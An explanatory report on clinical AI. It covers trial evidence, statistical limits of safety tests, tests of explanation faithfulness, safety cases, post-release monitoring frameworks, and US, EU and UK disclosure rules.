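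The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of strong evidence for an AI image reader. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women having routine mammograms to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and selected which mammograms would get two readers instead of one. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings.

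Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published a more informative result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to show that AI wasn't appreciably worse, and it did. The trial did not measure deaths, and it covered one AI system in one region. Its result supports London's argument that trials can justify using a system whose workings nobody understands.

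One of the largest prospective studies of language models in healthcare took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Of the patients contacted afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the tool reduced errors, though OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. It is much weaker evidence that patients recovered better, partly because most people who visit a clinic get better anyway.

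### What a clean test proves

A hospital might instead ask whether a model ever makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose reviewers check 300 cases and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this is about 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For n cases without a failure, the exact bound and a convenient approximation are:

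upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%. With one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases in total.

A test with no serious failures in 300 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. If the hospital uses the model 50,000 times a year, that could mean up to 500 serious failures. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show that.

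The calculation also depends on the cases being independent and similar to those the hospital will see. Thirty cases, each reworded ten times, are closer to 30 cases than to 300, and the bound for 30 is 9.5%. If only 15 of the 300 patients were pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is 18%. To test whether a triage model misses emergencies, reviewers need 300 emergencies. Emergencies made up 6% of the real Medicaid messages in Basu and colleagues' study, so a hospital with a similar mix would need about 5,000 messages.

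Reviewers can also overlook failures. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate.

### A separate protocol for explanations

A model can pass all five stages without anyone testing its explanations. A hospital that wants to show explanations to staff or use them in an audit should test them separately, on the exact versions of the model and explanation software it will run. Investigators should choose the cases and pass marks before they see any results.

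1. **Remove the named cause.** Suppose a risk score names low oxygen as its main reason for an alert. Investigators replace the oxygen level with a normal one and run the model again, then do the same with a variable that the explanation ranked low. In an invented test of 200 alerts, changing the top-ranked variable cancels 120 alerts and changing the low-ranked one cancels 18, which supports the explanation. If the second figure were 110, the ranking would be nearly worthless, because the model would be changing its answer after almost any edit. Where a record mentions the same finding several times, investigators need to change every mention.

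2. **Make harmless changes.** Investigators reorder the laboratory results, reword a sentence without changing its meaning, or trim a few pixels from the edge of a scan. They keep the cases in which the output stays the same, then count how many of the top three reasons also stay the same. A high count is necessary but proves little alone. The heat maps that barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights were very stable too.

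3. **Check the labels on local data.** For a feature labelled "chest tube", local radiologists could examine 100 images in which it is active and 100 similar ones in which it isn't, without knowing which are which. A label that was accurate at the developer's hospital may fail where doctors use a different kind of tube. Input variables need a similar check. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of zero apparently meant a normal one, so an explanation that cited a "low heart rate" would have misled anyone who didn't know.

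4. **Measure decisions.** Clinicians who see the advice and the explanation should make better decisions than those who see only the advice, in a test that includes wrong advice.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Passes | Fails | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the named cause | Better decisions | A heat map correctly highlights the ribs, but a busy clinician assumes that the model is responding to the lung behind them |
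| Harmless changes | Removing the named cause | A heat map outlines the heart on every X-ray, whatever the network used |
| Correct labels | Removing the named cause | A feature reliably detects chest tubes, but later layers ignore it |
| Removing the named cause | Harmless changes | The model uses whichever of two nearly identical measurements is higher, so a tiny edit changes the real reason |
| Better decisions | Removing the named cause | The explanation lists sound medical reasons that the model didn't use, and these remind the clinician what to check |

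The case in the last row is hard to fit under a single standard. An unfaithful explanation that improves decisions might be worth showing at the bedside, as long as nobody presents it as the model's real reason. But it would be useless to a developer looking for shortcuts the model has learned, and unfair to a patient trying to dispute a refusal of care. The hospital should therefore decide which task an explanation is for before deciding which tests it must pass.

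None of these tests measures the model's accuracy. A model that predicts sepsis from oxygen levels alone would be easy to explain faithfully but would miss many patients.

### Safety cases and the NHS proposal

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for this, DCB0129 for companies that make health software and DCB0160 for organisations that use it. They require a hazard log of what could go wrong and what has been done about it, a clinical safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitoring once the software is in use.

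The standards were written for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and they don't specify what evidence to provide about a model's reasoning. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a framework to fill that gap. The framework is a personal proposal by Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, and is not NHS policy. It adds explanations to the existing documents at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks, and monitoring it in use.

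Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis:

| Part of the safety case | In the simulated example | What a reviewer should also ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | SHAP values show heavy reliance on age and white cell count, and little on lactate and breathing rate, so the system may miss patients with unusual symptoms | The share of such patients that it does miss |
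| Control | The developer adds training data and retrains the model | A backup, such as nurses continuing their usual checks |
| Evidence | New explanations look more balanced, and clinicians review examples | Sensitivity for patients with unusual symptoms, before and after retraining |
| Remaining risk | Not stated | A figure, and a named person who accepts it |

The example is useful because it starts from a specific way the model could harm someone. Its evidence is weak, though, because a more balanced set of SHAP values doesn't show that the system now catches the patients it was missing. A model that relies more on lactate might even repeat a fault of Epic's first version, because doctors often order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues used that order as one sign of suspicion.

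To fill in the last row, the developer could test the retrained model on, say, 150 sepsis patients with unusual symptoms. If it missed 45 of them, the developer would report a miss rate of 30% in the safety case, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 38%. The hospital might accept that if nurses kept doing their usual checks, but not if the system replaced those checks.

Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. This seems right, because an explanation can suggest a hazard nobody had thought of, but results from patients are needed to show that the hazard is under control.

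### Monitoring after release

A safety case describes one version of a model at one time. Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's medicines and devices regulator, said in October 2026 that AI devices would need constant monitoring after approval instead of a single check beforehand, according to Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026). The hard part is deciding in advance which changes should lead to which actions.

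*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for assessing separately whether a new version of a medical AI system is fit to release and whether the version already in use is still safe. The framework has one module for managing data and retraining, one for measuring performance, and one for making decisions. The work comes mainly from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, and the Greek news site Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October 2026.

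For the first question, AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed benchmark, a group of patients whom the developer never uses for training. In the sepsis demonstration, the main rules apply in this order:

1. Reject the version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is only just above that limit, if its specificity is below 0.60, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
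3. Approve it on condition of closer monitoring if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or if there are concerns about fairness or explanations.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

AEGIS raises an alarm if the model version in use performs badly on the latest patients or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The drift score is the share of 34 important input variables whose values differ significantly between the new patients and earlier ones.

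Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on records from 20,336 intensive care patients and used 4,067 of them as the benchmark. They retrained a simple model repeatedly and deliberately introduced problems in the later rounds.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.723 to 0.753 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
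| 7 | Patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with badly distorted values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Normal records | 0.824 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with added noise and many wrong labels | 0.428 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Round 8 shows why the two questions need separate answers. The distorted records hardly affected the new model, but they were a sign that the version in use might be receiving data it couldn't handle. Round 7 shows that monitoring the inputs isn't enough, because the drift score was zero and only the benchmark revealed that the model had got worse.

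The demonstration also shows problems with the rules. In round 8, sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, which should have sent the model for clinical review. AEGIS approved it, although AEGIS had sent a slightly better model for review one round earlier. As printed, the rules also mean that a new version can receive full approval without a drift alarm when the drift score is between 0.70 and 0.90, even though a less worrying score of 0.50 would lead to closer monitoring.

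The model approved in round 9 had a false alarm rate of 14.4% among patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% in round 0. The rules allowed this because they compared the model with the first approved version only on sensitivity. Ward staff would notice twice as many false alarms, so a hospital should set limits on both sensitivity and the false alarm rate.

Choosing the benchmark is also difficult, as a second demonstration with brain tumour scans shows. The benchmark contained only scans from patients who had already been treated. When the researchers added a first batch of pre-treatment scans to the training data, the model did slightly better on the benchmark, and AEGIS approved it. As they added more, the model mostly got better at outlining tumours in pre-treatment scans but scored lower on the benchmark than the approved version, so AEGIS rejected the remaining five versions. Rejecting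 them is right for a clinic that mostly follows up treated patients, but may be wrong for a clinic that plans patients' first operations.

Afdideh and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and its thresholds only illustrative. Real changes are usually subtler than records with values multiplied by five, so the results don't show how early AEGIS would detect them. Afdideh and colleagues also suggest monitoring explanations, which is the fifth task for transparency. For example, a hospital could require closer supervision when the model's reliance on its main variables changes. Gigiu makes a similar proposal. In the sepsis demonstration, however, no decision depended on the explanations, so it isn't known whether they would have given an earlier warning than the drift score.

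### Why an update can invalidate feature labels

Farhad Abtahi, one of the Karolinska researchers, told Newsbeast that most AI devices are "locked" after approval and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. A hospital that monitors a model's internal features also has to validate the feature labels again after retraining, even when the new version is just as accurate.

Suppose part of a model calculates a risk from two neurons:

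risk score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the old version, neuron 1 responds to high potassium and neuron 2 to low potassium. Retraining happens to swap them, along with their weights:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Activity for a patient with high potassium (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Weights (w₁, w₂) | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Risk score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Label shown by the old monitoring software | "High potassium" | "Low potassium" |

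Both versions of the model give every patient the same score, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them. But the monitoring software still uses neuron 1 to detect high potassium, and it now labels high potassium as low and low potassium as high. A doctor who believed the label might give potassium to a patient who already has too much.

A little extra training may leave most of a model's features nearly unchanged, while retraining from a new random starting point can rearrange them completely. Labels from a sparse autoencoder trained on the old version can be wrong for the updated model.

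The hospital can guard against this by keeping a set of local cases for each label it relies on, including near misses such as low potassium for a "high potassium" feature. After every update, it reruns these cases and hides any label that no longer fits. Even if a label is correct in all 50 of 50 cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%, so labels that could affect treatment need more cases. A hospital that rents its model over the internet usually can't run this check itself, so the supplier would need to announce each update in advance and recheck the labels on cases like the hospital's own.

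## What regulators require clinical AI to disclose

The main rules on clinical AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly require disclosure about the product, such as its training data and test results. Some also require reasons for individual outputs, but only the EU's AI Act lets an assessor inspect a model's internal workings. None of the rules mentions feature labels, so a hospital that wants its supplier to recheck them after an update has to put that in the contract.

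### The independent-review test

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which brings it under the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
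2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, sets out how it reads each condition. The guidance does not bind developers, who can satisfy the fourth condition in other ways. It recommends that they provide:

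- the intended use, users and patients
- the input variables, with instructions on how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works in general, what data it relies on and how it did in clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

Most of these disclosures describe the product, but the FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one FDA example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites analyses a woman's record and her latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developer has stated the intended use and summarised its performance. The software is still a device because the developer has not disclosed which inputs it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

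Software for urgent decisions counts as a device even if it explains its output well. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the explanation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alert is therefore a device, however clear its explanation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA used to attach this limit to the third condition and has now moved it to the fourth, with little practical effect. It adds that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples suggest that software predicting a patient's risk of future heart attacks and strokes can be exempt, but software predicting risk over the next 24 hours is not.

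The FDA is more lenient with software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. Such software fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the FDA made changes this large without asking for public comment.

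### A risk score and a language model under the test

Suppose one company sells an additive score for a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, and another sells doctors a language model that suggests diagnoses.

| Condition | Additive risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met with single blood pressure readings, but not with hourly oxygen measurements, which count as a pattern | Met for typed text, but not if the doctor uploads a scan |
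| Medical information | Met if each variable has an accepted link to heart disease | Doubtful if nobody can verify the sources behind an answer |
| Recommendations to a professional | The FDA gives a similar score as an example it would not pursue | Met for a list of possible diagnoses, but not if patients use it |
| Independent review | Met if the developer discloses the curves, data and test results | Doubtful, for the reasons below |

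The additive score's curves show exactly how each variable affected the patient's result, which is an advantage except in urgent cases. The FDA would probably treat the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built as a device, even though it is just as readable, because staff would use it to decide whether to admit someone who might deteriorate within hours.

A black-box model can also qualify. The agency asks developers to describe the basis for a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software", and names AI as one possible method. A random forest that predicts long-term risk could plausibly pass if its developer disclosed the data and tests and listed the most important variables for each patient. The guidance does not require the developer to show that this list accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

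Whether the language model can disclose the basis for a recommendation depends largely on what "basis" means. A model can provide supporting evidence by citing a blood test and a guideline, both of which a doctor can check. But if "basis" means whatever caused the output, written reasoning is unreliable because it often omits what influenced the model, as the tests with misleading hints showed. The guidance fits the first meaning better, though its criticism of undisclosed key variables in the mammogram example supports the second.

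The range of questions a language model can get also makes the exemption harder to meet. A developer can describe validation for one heart score, but a language model might get a question about a rash and then one about a stroke in progress. To stay exempt, the developer would have to keep urgent questions out and show how well the model answers the rest.

A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that markets a chatbot for general use can therefore argue that it has no such intent, even if doctors use the chatbot for diagnosis every day.

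### Products that count as devices

A product that fails the test can still be sold under the ordinary device rules, but the FDA usually reviews evidence of its safety and effectiveness first. Software that reads medical images always fails the first condition, so making it interpretable would not exempt it from those rules.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They advise developers to consider who needs the information, when they need it in their work, and in what form. For example, a radiologist might need an on-screen warning that the software was never tested on children, while a hospital's purchasing committee needs the full test results. The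 principles are voluntary, and the phrase "when available" allows for models whose logic nobody can explain.

A device's developer also faces rules about changes. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. That could apply to the asthma term in a pneumonia model, which takes seconds to edit. Since 2022, however, US law has let a developer agree changes with the agency in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

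1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining once a year on recent patients.
2. A protocol for making and testing it, covering the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and how users will hear about the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose the plan for a sepsis model allows yearly retraining if sensitivity stays above 75% and the false alarm rate below 10%. The developer can release a version with 78% sensitivity and an 8% false alarm rate without a new submission. The plan does not cover a version with 82% sensitivity and a 14% false alarm rate, even though it catches more cases. The developer also cannot use the plan to offer the model for children if the FDA authorised it only for adults.

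The plan makes the developer responsible for performance after each update, but not for whether the displayed reasons remain accurate. A developer could add a check on feature labels to the protocol, though the rules do not require it.

The FDA has so far published only ideas for regulating generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, which is neither policy nor draft guidance. The paper suggests matching scrutiny to a device's autonomy and the clinical significance of its function. It also proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on medical training, in which a device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. The main evidence would then be the device's performance, much as London recommends.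 By the autumn, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which offered conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Disclosure in health-record software

Hospitals must use certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, which gives ONC, the federal office that certifies it, considerable influence over suppliers. From January 2025, a supplier whose certified software included a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about that tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's critical essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that suppliers had to name unsuitable uses for the tool and describe everything in plain language.

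This disclosure, often called a model card, described the product but did not explain any patient's score. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains that the disclosure duty would probably have covered language models, but only if the supplier of certified software provided them to support decisions. The duty did not cover a chatbot that a doctor had found independently.

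The disclosure duty ends on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the new rule, published on 28 October, removes all the disclosure requirements for predictive tools, along with the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks. ONC scaled back much of its original plan, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but still went ahead with ending these requirements.

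ONC proposed removing the disclosures because they had not been shown to be clinically useful and because White House policy is to deregulate AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them.

Some disclosure will continue. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check their remaining duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws. A developer that relies on the independent-review test still needs to tell clinicians about its data and testing, or the exemption may not apply. But the developer decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and the FDA usually doesn't check that decision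 before the product goes on sale.

### The European Union

The EU regulates clinical AI through two laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers to state a device's purpose, performance, limitations and remaining risks in the device's instructions. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The regulation does not require that a person be able to follow an algorithm.

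The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device is high-risk if it uses AI and needs a notified body's assessment, which covers most of the image readers and risk scores discussed so far. The main duties are:

- **Information for users.** A hospital must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where applicable, they must also describe any capability to provide information that helps explain an output.
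- **Human oversight.** The developer must design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign that work to people with the necessary training and authority.
- **Technical documentation.** The developer must record the system's design, data and testing for assessors. A device maker can combine this with its medical device file, and the same notified body can assess both.

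Unlike the US rules above, the Act also gives assessors, but not hospitals or patients, the right to look inside a model. A notified body can examine the training and test data. If every other reasonable way of checking the system has failed, it can also ask for the trained model and its parameters.

In Europe, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as a substantial modification, and so do not require a new assessment, if the developer specified them in advance and the notified body considered them in the first assessment. This resembles the American approach, but a European manufacturer must also satisfy the device law's rules on changes.

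The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Omnibus amendments of 2026 postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities about who may receive healthcare services. The Medical Device Regulation applies throughout this period. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. If that becomes law, some of these duties may apply to clinical AI in another form, or later.

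### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers have argued for years about whether Europeans have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects is wholly automated. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that this covers only how a system works in general. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in its preamble, which is not binding. Others interpret the binding articles more broadly.

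The EU's Court of Justice largely adopted the generous reading in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. If the company claimed a trade secret, an authority or court would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

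The ruling covers only some medical decisions, because a doctor who considers a model's advice and then decides has not made a wholly automated decision. But in 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So if staff simply reject everyone below a cut-off, the woman refused a rehabilitation place on a score of 0.31 has a good argument that the score decided her case, and that the hospital must tell her how living alone affected her score.

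The AI Act also gives people a right to ask whoever used a system to explain its role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that they believe harm their health, safety or rights. The right covers only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The rehabilitation patient might qualify if a public authority used the score to decide who was eligible for care. If an image reader misread a patient's X-ray, the patient would normally not qualify, because the reader is high-risk as a medical device rather than as a listed use.

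Neither law gives patients access to a model's features or weights. A hospital that buys a black-box system can't easily give reasons that the supplier never provided. The laws' effect on patients therefore depends on what the hospital demanded when it bought the system.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medical device regulations require evidence of safety and performance, and its device regulator helped write the 2024 transparency principles, but neither requires developers to use an interpretable model. NHS organisations and their suppliers also need safety cases. UK data protection law entitles people to receive information about significant automated decisions, contest them and obtain human intervention, with stricter limits on decisions that use health data. More rules may follow. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating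 genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an October 2026 conference in Boston.

### Does the law require interpretable models?

Regulators in these places do not require a clinical AI model to be interpretable. Developers can sell a neural network that nobody understands if they provide the required evidence and documents, and many already do.

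| Rule | Disclosure about the product | Reasons for one output | Access to internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US independent-review test | Yes | Partly | No |
| Transparency principles (voluntary) | Yes | When available | No |
| US plans for future changes | Yes, mainly to the FDA | No | No |
| US health-record rules | Ends 28 December 2026 | No | No |
| EU device law | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Help with interpreting outputs | For assessors, as a last resort |
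| EU AI Act, right to explanation | No | Yes, for listed uses | No |
| EU and UK data protection law | General information | Yes, for some automated decisions | No |

In the United States, using an interpretable model makes it easier for decision-support software to pass the independent-review test, and passing spares the developer an FDA review. This gives developers an incentive to use interpretable models, but the incentive is weakest in radiology, where most AI devices are used and the exemption is not available.

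### Too little or too much

The American health-record rule is the best evidence for critics who think the rules are too weak. Most US hospitals with predictive AI get models from their record supplier, the kind of company the disclosure duty covered. Legal 500 expects many of the removed functions to depend on contracts instead, but a small hospital has little power to negotiate with a supplier it can't easily replace. Hospital committees need the information in model cards to decide whether a model suits their patients, and the developer normally has it already. These committees were always likelier readers than bedside clinicians, who may have rarely benefited from the cards, as ONC says.

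Another weakness is that regulators ask for explanations without asking whether they accurately reflect how the model works. In the US, a developer could present a plausible but unfaithful list of key variables and appear to satisfy the independent-review test. The EU's rules on interpreting outputs do not set a standard for faithfulness either.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's idea of matching scrutiny to risk, but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The case against the disclosure duty also rests on cost. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports an official estimate that the whole HTI-5 rule will save more than $1.5 billion, but most of the rule's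 provisions have nothing to do with AI, so the figure is weak evidence of what model cards cost. Hospitals may not see the savings, because ONC assumes that developers will spend them on new technology instead of cutting prices.

Rules about the form of advice can also work against patients. The FDA's third condition favours a list of options over a single answer, presumably because a list leaves more to the clinician. But in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it was a plain diagnosis. One experiment with an old model is not enough to justify rewriting the rule, but it gives the agency reason to ask developers how clinicians respond to a format before treating that format as safer.
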